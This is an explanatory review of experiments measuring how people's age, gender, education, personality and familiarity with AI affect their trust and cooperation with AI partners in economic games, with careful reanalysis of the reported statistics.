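# How age, gender, education and prior familiarity with LLMs shape trust and cooperation with AI systems

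## What trust and cooperation with AI mean and how experiments measure them

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Many people use them as tools, to draft a letter or look something up. They also increasingly book, bargain or answer on someone's behalf, and the person on the other side has to decide how to treat them. Psychologists and economists study that decision with questionnaires and with economic games, which are short experiments where participants' choices affect how much money they and a partner take home. Some also study whether age, gender, education or earlier use of LLMs makes a difference to whether people trust AI and cooperate with it.

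### Stated trust, reliance, behavioural trust and cooperation

The word "trust" covers several different outcomes in this literature. One common definition is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions matter to you and whom you may be unable to monitor or control. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition to studies of trust between people, and notes that researchers who study machines more often describe trust as an attitude, which then influences how far a person relies on the machine. People's behaviour can differ from their attitude. A commuter may say in a survey that she distrusts AI and still follow the route her phone picks, because she has no time to compare maps.

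Stated trust is the trust a person reports in a questionnaire, for example by ticking "somewhat agree" next to the sentence "AI systems are trustworthy". Such questions are inexpensive to put to thousands of people, but respondents face no consequences for answering inaccurately, and some will give the answer that looks good. Reliance on advice means acting on what an AI recommends, as when a student accepts a chatbot's correction to an essay. More reliance is not always better, because people can rely on advice too much or too little given its quality.

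People show behavioural trust when they make a choice that exposes them to loss. For example, someone who lets an AI agent book a non-refundable flight with her card will lose the fare if the agent picks the wrong day. Li and colleagues point out that economic games have an advantage over questionnaires because they record real decisions and give people less room to describe themselves flatteringly.

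Cooperation means choosing the option that is better for both sides even though another option would benefit the chooser more. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who can either let a car in from a side road or push on. If the waiting car is self-driving and has no passengers, the driver may push on because she trusts it completely to brake. The same person can therefore trust a machine highly and cooperate with it little.

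### The trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Economists measure behavioural trust with the trust game. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version in which two players each start with 5 units of experimental money. The sender either keeps everything or sends 2 units. If the sender sends them, the experimenter triples them to 6, and the receiver decides how much to give back.

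Suppose Ana sends her 2 units and the receiver returns 3. Ana ends with 6 and the receiver with 8, so both have gained. If the receiver returns nothing, Ana ends with 3 and the receiver with 11. Ana's choice to send measures behavioural trust, and the amount returned measures the receiver's trustworthiness. Ana might also send because she is generous or enjoys a gamble. This is one reason researchers compare what people send to an AI with what they send to a human, and do not draw strong conclusions from either figure alone.

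The Prisoner's Dilemma measures cooperation. Both players choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice, and each either cooperates or defects. Dvorak and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 5, partner 5 | You 1, partner 8 |
| You defect | You 8, partner 1 | You 3, partner 3 |

A player called Ben and his partner each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If his partner cooperates, Ben gets 5 units by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If his partner defects, Ben gets 1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting earns him more either way. His partner faces the same payoffs, and if both reason this way, they get 3 each instead of the 5 each they could have had by cooperating. Together, the pair earns 10 units from mutual cooperation, 9 when one exploits the other and 6 from mutual defection.

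Players may meet once (a one-shot game) or play several rounds with the same partner (a repeated game). In a repeated game, a player who defects may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds, which gives players a reason to cooperate. A one-shot game removes that reason, so cooperation in it is better evidence of how a person is disposed towards the partner.

### Exploitation and the fear of exploitation

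Players can defect for different reasons, and the choice alone does not show which one applies. If Ben expects his partner to defect, he may defect to get 3 units instead of 1. If he expects his partner to cooperate, he may defect to get 8 instead of 5. In the first case he is protecting himself, and he might cooperate with a more trustworthy partner. In the second he is exploiting his partner, and more trust would not make him cooperate.

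Karpus and colleagues separated the two motives by asking players what they expected their partner to do. They recruited people in the United States, told each one whether the partner was a human or an AI, and had the AI cooperate as often as human players had in the same role. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 201 participants, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. Expectations differed less, with 59% expecting a human partner to cooperate and 52% expecting the AI to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among players who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe this pattern as one of unequal obligations, in which people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate yet feel less bound to cooperate in return.

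These Prisoner's Dilemma figures are not very reliable. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, and got a p-value of 0.028 for the overall gap. A two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.055, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. Also, the experiment randomly assigned players to face a human or the AI, but players formed their own expectations, so those who expected cooperation from the AI may differ from those who expected it from a human.

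Their trust game avoids both difficulties. The first player could stop, leaving 30 points each, or continue. If the first player continued, the second chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the partner. The second player took no risk, because the partner had already cooperated. First players, who did take a risk, showed about as much behavioural trust in the AI (78% continued) as in a human (74%). Second players cooperated much less with the AI, with 34% choosing the equal split compared with 75% of those who faced a human.

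### The machine penalty

Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for how much less people cooperate with machines than with humans in the same game. Dvorak and colleagues ran the largest study covered here that involves an LLM. About 2,900 people, recruited online and fairly representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and education, played five two-player games. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT could make the decision for one of the two players. That player still kept the earnings, so a participant who took advantage of ChatGPT took money from a person.

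In some versions, chance determined whether ChatGPT made the partner's decision, while in others the partner chose whether to delegate it. Two thirds of the participants knew whether they were facing a human or ChatGPT, and gave a separate answer for each in every situation. The remaining third chose without knowing. Participants did not learn the results of one game before playing the next.

Participants cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma 56% of the time with a human and 49% of the time with ChatGPT. In the trust game, 74% sent money to a human and 62% sent it to ChatGPT. Receivers returned an average of 2.55 of the 6 units when a human had decided to send the money and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. Gaps this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of this size. Each participant answered for both partners, one after the other, which makes the comparison precise but also makes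 the contrast between human and machine obvious. Some people may therefore have answered differently for the two partners because they thought they were expected to.

Participants who did not know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT behaved as they would with a human, even though they expected many partners to delegate to ChatGPT. The loss therefore came from knowing that ChatGPT would decide, not from how it played, which no participant saw. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who defected out of fear was mistaken. In the trust game it returned little, so people who declined to send it money made a reasonable choice without knowing it.

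Another of the five games, the Stag Hunt, helps to show whether people cooperate less with AI because they want to exploit it or because they fear it won't cooperate. Two cooperators get 8 units each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 5, so players gain nothing by exploiting a partner. Cooperation still fell from 76% with humans to 70% with ChatGPT. Some participants must have doubted that ChatGPT would cooperate, or wanted to finish ahead of it even if they earned less themselves. Doubt fits their other answers, because they rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). Karpus and colleagues saw a drop of the same size in their own Stag Hunt, from 86% to 80%, but with 205 players they could not distinguish it from chance. Exploitation is therefore the better explanation of the results in their trust game, but mistrust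 probably also contributes to lower cooperation with AI.

*Exploiting the machine*, a working paper by Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played one-shot and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They played either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted as a human would and on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a human in the one-shot games, but less likely to do so in the repeated games, which ran for a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also recorded players' beliefs, and counted a choice as exploitation when a player defected while expecting the partner to cooperate. People exploited the artificial agent more often than they exploited a human.

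The absence of a gap in one-shot play is hard to reconcile with the results of the two online experiments. ChatGPT also had a human behind it, so people's reluctance to exploit a machine with a human behind it cannot be the whole explanation. A small difference in the first rounds may grow as the partners react to each other, but this is a guess.

A wider survey also suggests that the penalty is not constant. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 that compared how people treated human partners and artificial partners that performed equally well. People were clearly less generous to artificial partners, for example when they alone decided how to divide a sum of money. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in stated trust, behavioural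 trust or strategic choices in economic games. Their artificial partners include simple rule-based programs and robots as well as generative AI, and they count reliance on a partner as behavioural trust, so their categories do not exactly match the ones above. Even so, the penalty seems to depend on the game and the partner, and the seven-point effect that Dvorak and colleagues measured in the Prisoner's Dilemma is modest.

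Cooperation also depends on how the AI partner is instructed to behave. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran Prisoner's Dilemmas with 1,152 students in China, some of whom played against GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to be cooperative, selfish or fair-minded, which meant giving weight to both players' interests but slightly more to its own. Players exchanged messages before each choice and met a new partner every round. Students cooperated with the fair-minded partner about as much as with other students, even when they knew it was a machine. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish partner and with the cooperative one, which always kept its promises. The messages may have contributed to cooperation with the fair-minded partner, a possibility that *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) considers for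 repeated games. But messages alone cannot explain the result, since all three kinds of partner sent them.

### When a group difference concerns AI

Suppose an experimenter has two groups of people, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI, and group A cooperates more. Group A may be friendlier to AI in particular or to everyone, and the experimenter can tell which only by also pairing both groups with human partners. The invented numbers below show two cases with the same gap in cooperation with the AI.

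| Invented cooperation rates | With humans | With AI | Machine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, group A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| World 1, group B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| World 2, group A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| World 2, group B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

In both worlds, group A cooperates with the AI 20 points more often than group B does. In world 1, group A also cooperates with humans 20 points more often, so the gap reflects a general difference in cooperation rather than anything specific to AI. In world 2, the groups cooperate equally with humans and differ only when the partner is an AI. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor (here, switching from a human to an AI partner) depends on another (here, the group). Its size is group B's penalty, or drop in cooperation when the partner is an AI, minus group A's. This is 10 − 10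 = 0 points in world 1 and 25 − 5 = 20 points in world 2. An experiment with only AI partners cannot distinguish the two worlds, however many people take part.

Playing with an AI instead of a human affected cooperation differently in the United States and Japan. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones. Among second players in the trust game, cooperation fell from 75% with humans to 34% with the AI in the United States, and from 66% to 56% in Japan.

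The researchers tested the difference between the two countries using odds, the number of cooperators for every defector. In the United States, 55 second players cooperated with a human and 18 did not, so the odds were about 3.1. With the AI, 26 cooperated and 51 did not, so the odds were about 0.5. Dividing the odds with the AI by the odds with a human gives 0.17 for the United States and 0.65 for Japan. The Japanese ratio is nearly four times the American one, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.006). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics.

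In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI (36%) than with humans (49%), while Japanese participants cooperated at about the same rate with both (42% and 41%). But when the researchers compared the two countries directly, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the difference between the countries' drops in cooperation was not significant (p = 0.33). Finding a clear effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the groups differ. Researchers have to test the difference itself, which takes many more participants than detecting a drop in cooperation within one group.

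Dvorak and colleagues made this kind of comparison between individuals. They combined each participant's decisions into an index of how far the choices raised the players' earnings, and measured how much the index fell when ChatGPT replaced the human partner. Traits that predict this fall therefore predict how differently people treat AI and humans. The index fell less for older participants and for those who found AI trustworthy. Earlier experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. Nearly half of the participants had used it, but a single use was enough to count.

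## An online trust game with robots and AI in 2019

*Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) reports a trust game that a team from two Finnish universities ran with American players in April 2019. The players' partners were described as robots or AI, and the team knew of no earlier trust game on the subject. The team recorded each player's age, gender, income, personality and several kinds of familiarity with robots, so the study covers most of the traits at issue here in a single sample. However, the partners were only names on a screen, and the game took place more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so players who read "an artificial intelligence" could not have pictured a system like it.

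### Six partners and an imaginary $1,000

The researchers recruited 1,077 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Participants imagined having $1,000 and chose how much of it to send to another player, who would receive triple that amount and could return any part of it. No other player ever responded, and every participant earned $0.90 for the survey regardless of their choice.

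Chance determined which of six partners each participant saw. The partner was called either Michael or jdrx894, and was a robot, an AI or had no description at all. These are the average sums that participants sent:

| Partner's name | Robot | AI | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | $460 | $455 | $416 |
| jdrx894 | $540 | $493 | $489 |

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not send less to robots and AI, or more to a partner with a human name. Across both names, robots received about $498, AI $473 and the undescribed partners $454, differences that could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12). Michael received $63 less than jdrx894 (p = 0.001). Oksanen and colleagues, who did not test a woman's name, suggest that people may have sent Michael less because the name is male, since people in other economic games tend to consider men less trustworthy than women.

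The sample was large enough to show that the AI label was unlikely to have caused a big drop in trust. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, of $27 less to $65 more than an undescribed partner received.

But participants could have taken the undescribed partner, "jdrx894", for either a person or a bot. The researchers recognised this and changed their hypotheses to refer to unspecified partners instead of "human" ones. They did not check what participants believed about the partner or whether they had noticed the label. Half the participants finished the whole game in 44 seconds or less. The experiment therefore shows that the labels made little difference to an imaginary payment, but not that people trusted machines as much as they trusted humans.

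### Who sent more to robots and AI

Oksanen and colleagues combined the robot and AI groups and ran a regression to find out which people sent more. The regression estimates how the sum differs with each characteristic when the others stay the same. It covered 710 participants, and the average sum in these groups was $486.

| Characteristic | Difference in sum sent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or over (compared with under 40) | +$91 | below 0.001 |
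| Woman (compared with man) | −$28 | 0.27 |
| Household income under $35,000 (compared with $35,000–$154,999) | −$58 | 0.034 |
| Household income of $155,000 or more (same comparison) | −$95 | 0.079 |
| Degree in technology or engineering | +$59 | 0.045 |
| Had come across something about robots online | +$48 | 0.046 |
| Robot self-efficacy, per point | +$14 | below 0.001 |
| Openness to experience, per point | +$8 | 0.022 |
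| Conscientiousness, per point | −$13 | 0.003 |
| Extraversion, per point | +$1 | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness, per point | +$1 | 0.77 |
| Neuroticism, per point | +$2 | 0.52 |

Scores for self-efficacy and each personality trait ranged from 3 to 21. All the characteristics together, including employment, explained 9% of the variation in the sums, so they are poor predictors of what any one person would do.

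The age result conflicts with earlier research, cited in the study, in which older people trusted robots less. The gender result is inconclusive because the data are consistent with women sending anywhere from $76 less than men to $21 more.

The strongest predictor was robot self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they could learn to use robots, learn simple robot programming and teach others to use robots. Two people a typical distance apart on this scale (3.6 points) differed by about $52. Someone who has never touched a robot can still score 21, so the scale measures confidence rather than experience or knowledge. The question about online exposure was an even looser measure of experience or knowledge. It asked whether people had "heard, read, or seen anything about robots" on social media, forums or blogs, and 52% said yes.

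A third of the participants had used or interacted with a robot. Self-efficacy raised the sums less among these participants than among the rest (p = 0.038). Among very confident people, those with hands-on experience sent less. Oksanen and colleagues think that people who know robots well may be more sceptical of them. They may be right, but the question about experience did not distinguish owning a robot vacuum cleaner from working beside an industrial arm.

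Several of these p-values fall just under 0.05, and with 14 coefficients in the main model, one or two such results can easily occur by chance. Only the results for age, self-efficacy and conscientiousness would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests, so the evidence on technical degrees, online exposure and low income is much weaker.

The study also provides less evidence about education than it seems to. People with a technology or engineering degree sent more than everyone else, a group that includes both historians with doctorates and people who left school at 16. The researchers recorded general education but left it out of the regression. About 66% of the participants aged 25 or over had a college degree, compared with 39% of Americans that age, but there were still enough non-graduates that this imbalance alone would not hide an effect of education.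 A bigger problem is that people who earn money from online tasks are probably more comfortable with technology than others with the same schooling.

### Trust in machines or trust in anyone

The regression left out the 357 participants whose partner had no description, so it did not test whether age, self-efficacy or personality also predicted the sums sent to those partners. People over 40 may send more to robots because they trust robots or because they send more to everyone, and the published results fit both explanations equally well.

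The researchers could still run this test on their data, but it might not settle much. If age made no difference with the undescribed partners, a rough calculation suggests that a sample of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting that age mattered more with machines. The comparison would also lack a partner whom participants knew to be human.

The money was also imaginary, so participants risked nothing, and the sums they sent are closer to questionnaire answers than to behavioural trust. *Economic Games on the Internet* compared unpaid games on Mechanical Turk with games for up to $1, and found that people gave away less when the money was real. That result comes from the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another. In trust games across six countries, *The determinants of trust* found that altruism was more relevant to how much people sent than the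 return they expected was. Some of the traits in the regression may therefore predict how freely people give away imaginary money.

The order of the questions matters most for self-efficacy. Participants reported their age, income and personality before the game and answered the questions about robots after it. Someone who has just sent $800 to a robot may describe herself as confident with robots, if only to be consistent. Dvorak and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about ChatGPT use before their games.

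### Personality and reciprocity towards bots

Personality could explain some of the apparent effect of familiarity. A curious person may both try new technology early and take more chances on strangers, and a researcher who measured only technology use would attribute the trust to that use. Oksanen and colleagues included personality in their model to account for this, and self-efficacy still predicted the sums participants gave. But they measured each trait with only three questions, so the adjustment was rough.

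Unlike the 2019 study, *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) measured the personality of people who faced either a human or a bot. Its 539 online participants all played second in the trust game that Karpus and colleagues had used, choosing between an equal split and taking everything. The experiment therefore measured reciprocity, or whether people repay trust, rather than trust itself. Some participants, chosen by lottery, were paid their earnings in cash, at £2.00 for taking everything and £1.40 for sharing.

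Of the participants facing a human, 58% shared, compared with 42% of those facing a bot. People who scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, shared more often. Each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with an increase in sharing of 11.5 percentage points. Agreeableness had a smaller effect (6.8 points), which was no longer significant once the model included the other traits. Neither openness nor extraversion made a significant difference.

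None of the four traits significantly changed the gap between how participants treated humans and bots. Honest and humble people shared more with both humans and bots than others did. If Upadhyaya and Galizzi had tested only bots, they might have concluded that such people are especially well disposed towards bots.

The data are too imprecise to support Upadhyaya and Galizzi's further conclusion that personality matters just as much with bots as with humans. The researchers chose their sample size to detect the overall gap between human and bot partners, not to test whether that gap varies with personality. The margin of error on the honesty-humility result is wide enough that the trait could have no effect with bots, or twice the effect it has with humans. The estimated gap was larger among more open people, though this could be chance (p of about 0.06).

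In the same experiment, women and men shared at almost the same rate. Older participants shared slightly less often, by about 3 percentage points per decade of age, whereas older participants in the 2019 study sent more. Neither earlier experience with bots, which 74% reported, nor general attitudes towards AI made a significant difference. These estimates combine both kinds of partner, so they describe reciprocity in general, not reactions to bots.

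Participants did not know who, if anyone, would receive the bot's earnings. Upadhyaya and Galizzi point to experiments by von Schenk and colleagues in which people repaid machines when a human would collect the money, but not when nobody would or when participants weren't told. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect a reasonable belief that sharing with a bot benefits no one.

Another study from before ChatGPT also found a trait that had the same effect with humans and machines. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, asked 171 volunteers to guess whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the previous one. Some received advice supposedly from earlier players, and others received advice from an AI. People who felt more in control of their own lives followed advice from either source less often. The result is only loosely comparable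 with the trust games because the task measured reliance on advice and the volunteers were mostly young women.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, corrected two weaknesses of the 2019 experiment. They told participants explicitly that the partner was "a human" or "an AI agent", and they paid real money, although 10 tokens were worth only 10 pence. The 400 participants matched the United States population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. On average, participants sent 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI (p = 0.04).

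The gap between humans and AI depended on how the instructions described the other player. Both received 6.3 tokens when described as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant. When described as an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself, humans received 4.85 tokens and AI 3.47. The result needs repeating because Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected the other player's skill to matter most for trust in AI, and the evidence that the gap varied was modest (p = 0.04).

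The overall drop of 12% would have been about $56 in the 2019 game, which is outside the range that fits those data, so a small sample doesn't explain why Oksanen and colleagues saw no drop. Friendly wording doesn't explain it either, since they called every partner an "opponent". The difference may be due to the other experiment's clearly human comparison, its use of real money, or the years of news about AI between the two experiments. Dvorak and colleagues also used a clearly human partner and paid participants, and found less trust in AI. But the American first players in the study by Karpus and colleagues, who had real money at stake, trusted the AI about as much as a human.

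Zhou and colleagues pooled 18 studies of behavioural trust and found no significant gap on average, but results varied considerably between studies. They looked for participant characteristics that made the gap larger or smaller, and found none with robust support. Comparing whole studies can easily miss differences between individuals.

The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues supports the 2019 result on age more than the results on familiarity. Older participants showed a smaller penalty for ChatGPT, but those who had used it before did not. People over 40 may therefore have given larger sums in 2019 partly because of how they view machines. The finding on earlier ChatGPT use does not contradict the 2019 result on robot self-efficacy, because having used a chatbot once is different from feeling able to master a robot.

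Recent surveys agree with the 2019 study on openness but differ on conscientiousness. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* found that positive attitudes among 253 Chinese medical students rose with openness (a correlation of 0.37) and fell with conscientiousness (−0.21). In Japan, *GAAIS-J* found that positive attitudes rose equally with both traits (0.30). *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance*, which pooled dozens of studies of university students, found that acceptance of technology also rose with both traits (0.31 and 0.24). All three rely on self-reported attitudes and have no human partner for comparison, so they cannot show whether open people trust AI in particular.

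Experience with AI may also matter differently for different personalities. Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, surveyed 502 users of generative AI in China and South Korea and sorted them into personality types. The difference between experienced and newer users varied by type. In the "outgoing-unstructured" group, which reported the highest trust, experienced users depended on AI about as much as newer users did. The survey excluded people who had never used generative AI, so it cannot show whether starting to use it changes people's trust in it.

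## Women and men playing against AI in a British experiment

The 2019 trust game could not settle whether women and men treat machines differently, partly because it had no clearly human partners for comparison. For *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) recruited 402 people online, 223 women and 179 men, for a UK experiment in July 2023. Each participant played Prisoner's Dilemmas against both partners labelled human and partners labelled AI.

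### Ten games with ten partners

If both players cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 30. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 points and the cooperator earned none. Points were worth money, and the average bonus was £3.91. Another 55 people failed a quiz on the rules and did not play.

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner, so every game was one-shot. In the first two rounds, participants saw only the label "human" or "bot", in random order. In the other eight, they played one human and one bot with each of four gender labels: male, female, non-binary or fluid, and not identifying with a gender. In every round, participants chose whether to cooperate and predicted what their partner would do.

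The partners were fictitious, and a computer picked their moves at random. Participants read that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing each other, and then had to identify with a gender. Nothing suggested that the bots were chatbots, so the results concern AI in general rather than LLMs. Bazazi and colleagues added random waits of one to five seconds between rounds to make the human partners more believable, but acknowledged that some participants might still have had doubts.

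### The machine penalty in women and men

The published article covers the eight rounds with gender labels. An earlier preprint, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), covers all ten.

| Cooperation rates | With humans | With AI | Machine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ten rounds | 53.9% | 53.0% | 0.9 points |
| Men, ten rounds | 49.2% | 44.9% | 4.3 points |
| Women, eight rounds | 52.9% | 51.9% | 1.0 points |
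| Men, eight rounds | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points |

Bazazi and colleagues tested the penalty separately in men and women. It was just significant among men (p = 0.05) and far from significant among women (p = 0.67), and they concluded that men treated humans and AI differently while women did not. However, they did not test the interaction effect, which would show whether the penalty was larger among men than among women. As in the comparison of the United States and Japan, separate tests cannot establish such a difference.

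The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. Over ten rounds, the men's penalty exceeds the women's by 4.3 − 0.9 = 3.4 points. Women made 1,115 choices with each kind of partner, and men made 895. The variance of a cooperation rate p based on n independent choices is p(1 − p)/n. Adding the variances for human and AI partners and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the women's penalty and 2.4 for the men's. The standard error of the 3.4-point difference is √(2.1² + 2.4²), or about 3.2 points.

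The penalty is 3.4 points larger among men than among women, but this difference is barely larger than its standard error (p of about 0.28). The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 points smaller among men to 9.6 points larger. In the eight rounds reported in the published article, the difference is 4.2 points, which is also not statistically significant (p of about 0.23). The evidence for a penalty among men is itself weaker than it looks, because the p-value over all ten rounds is about 0.07.

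This calculation treats every choice as independent, although each person made ten of them. Someone who cooperates with everybody raises both of her group's rates equally, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the true standard error could be smaller than 3.2 points. If half of the variation in choices came from stable differences in how cooperative people are, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the p-value about 0.13. The standard error could also be larger than 3.2 points if people of the same sex varied a lot in how they reacted to AI. The data are public, so anyone could fit a model that accounts for who made each choice. An experiment like this would need about 1,400 to 2,700 participants to reliably detect a real difference of 3.4 points.

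The evidence that women cooperated more than men in general is stronger, but not as strong as the article suggests. In the eight labelled rounds, women cooperated about 52% of the time and men 45%. Bazazi and colleagues report a z-score of 5.63 for this gap, but their percentages give about 4.0. Repeated choices are a bigger problem here because a habitual cooperator is counted eight times, and her general tendency to cooperate doesn't cancel out when women are compared with men. If half of the variation came from stable differences between people, the p-value would rise to about 0.06.

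### The small overall penalty

Overall, participants cooperated with humans in 50.7% of the labelled rounds and with AI in 47.8%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.105). In the American game reported by Karpus and colleagues, which had the same structure, the gap was 13 percentage points. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels made their bots seem more human, and say that testing this would require an experiment with and without the labels.

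The two opening rounds come close to that experiment, because players had not yet seen any gender labels. If the preprint and the article differ only in those rounds, subtracting one set of counts from the other shows how people played in them. They cooperated about 56% of the time with both humans and bots. Men cooperated about 54% of the time with both, so the men's penalty came entirely from the rounds with gender labels.

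The margin of error on the opening rounds is about 7 points either way, and about 10 for men alone. Even so, these rounds provide no evidence that gender labels shrank the penalty. Growing doubts about the human partners are also a poor explanation for the small gap, since participants had met at most one other partner by then. The American estimate was also imprecise, so there may be little to explain.

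### Exploitation by women and men

Bazazi and colleagues attribute men's lower cooperation with AI to a greater tendency to exploit it. They used participants' predictions to separate exploitation from distrust, which here means defecting against a partner who is expected to defect. Men exploited AI more than women did, but they also exploited humans more. Over ten rounds, exploitation accounted for 27.2% of women's defections against humans and 38.4% of their defections against AI. For men, the shares were 32.1% and 43.0%. The share was therefore higher against AI by 11.2 points for women and 10.9 points for men.

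Shares of defections can mislead when the number of defections also changes, so it helps to convert them into shares of all choices:

| Share of all choices | With humans | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, exploitation | 12.5% | 18.0% | +5.5 points |
| Women, distrust | 33.6% | 28.9% | −4.6 points |
| Men, exploitation | 16.3% | 23.7% | +7.4 points |
| Men, distrust | 34.5% | 31.4% | −3.1 points |

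Women exploited AI more often than they exploited humans, but they defected out of distrust less often with AI. These changes nearly cancelled out, so women cooperated with both kinds of partner 53% of the time, although their reasons for defecting differed. Among men, exploitation rose slightly more and distrust fell slightly less than among women, so men's cooperation rate was 4.3 points lower with AI than with humans. The rise in exploitation differs between the sexes by only about 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.4.

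Exploitation in this sense could increase without any loss of goodwill towards AI. If participants expected bots to cooperate more often, some defections would count as exploitation rather than distrust, even if nobody had become more willing to take advantage of a cooperative partner. The results for the partner's gender label show how much such expectations can matter.

### What the partner's gender label changed

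Participants reacted much more strongly to the partner's gender than to whether it was a human or a bot.

| Partner's label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

Participants cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male, by 23 points when the partner was human and 15 points when it was AI. Each participant saw all the labels, so the contrast may have led some to exaggerate the difference in their choices. The gap for AI partners is still remarkable, since only an icon and a line of text indicated their gender.

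Cooperation with female bots was 7 points lower than with female humans (p = 0.038), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons. None of the other three labels showed a significant gap between bots and humans. A test across all the labels found no evidence that their effects differed between humans and AI (p = 0.49).

Bazazi and colleagues emphasise that participants exploited female partners the most. Exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against partners labelled female and 18.4% of those against partners labelled male. These figures have the weakness just described, but here the article gives enough detail to correct for it. For female partners, participants cooperated and expected cooperation in 52.9% of rounds, and defected while expecting cooperation in another 20.1%. They therefore expected cooperation in 73% of rounds, and in those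 rounds they defected 28% of the time (20.1 divided by 73). The same calculation for every label, with human and AI partners combined, gives:

| Partner's label | Expected the partner to cooperate | Defected when expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 28% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 66% | 34% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 61% | 31% |
| Male | 40% | 28% |

Participants who expected cooperation were just as likely to exploit a male partner as a female one. Overall, participants exploited female partners more often because they expected many more of them to cooperate. This suggests that the gender label mainly changed what people thought the partner would do. Participants gave their choice and their prediction on the same screen, so some may also have adjusted the prediction to justify the choice.

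Bazazi and colleagues write in their summary that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. Their results suggest the opposite, since participants most often gave distrust as their reason for defecting when they were playing against male-labelled humans. Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), describes distrust of male AI and male humans as comparable, which fits the cooperation rates better.

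Women responded to the label more than men did:

| Participants | Female human | Male human | Female AI | Male AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 69% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Men | 54% | 40% | 48% | 36% |

With human partners, women cooperated 31 percentage points more often with women than with men, while men's cooperation rates differed by 14 points depending on the partner's gender. A difference this large between women and men would rarely arise by chance (p of about 0.01, treating choices as independent). With AI partners, the gaps were 17 points for women and 12 for men, too close to distinguish statistically.

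Women may not be indifferent to whether a partner is a machine. In the table, they cooperated 8 points less with female bots than with female humans, but 6 points more with male bots than with male humans. Men cooperated less with bots under both labels. Each of these gaps has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the pattern may be noise, but a different mix of labels might have changed the average difference between women's cooperation with bots and with humans.

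Bazazi and colleagues combined participants' attitudes towards AI, their comfort with technology and the devices they owned into a single score. It was weakly associated with cooperation, but the association faded once their model included gender. The attitude and comfort measures came from questions asked after the games, when participants rated 19 statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and reported how comfortable they were with various technologies, including generative AI. The researchers did not ask whether participants had used ChatGPT or similar tools, so they could not separate gender from experience with LLMs.

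### The Monte Carlo benchmark

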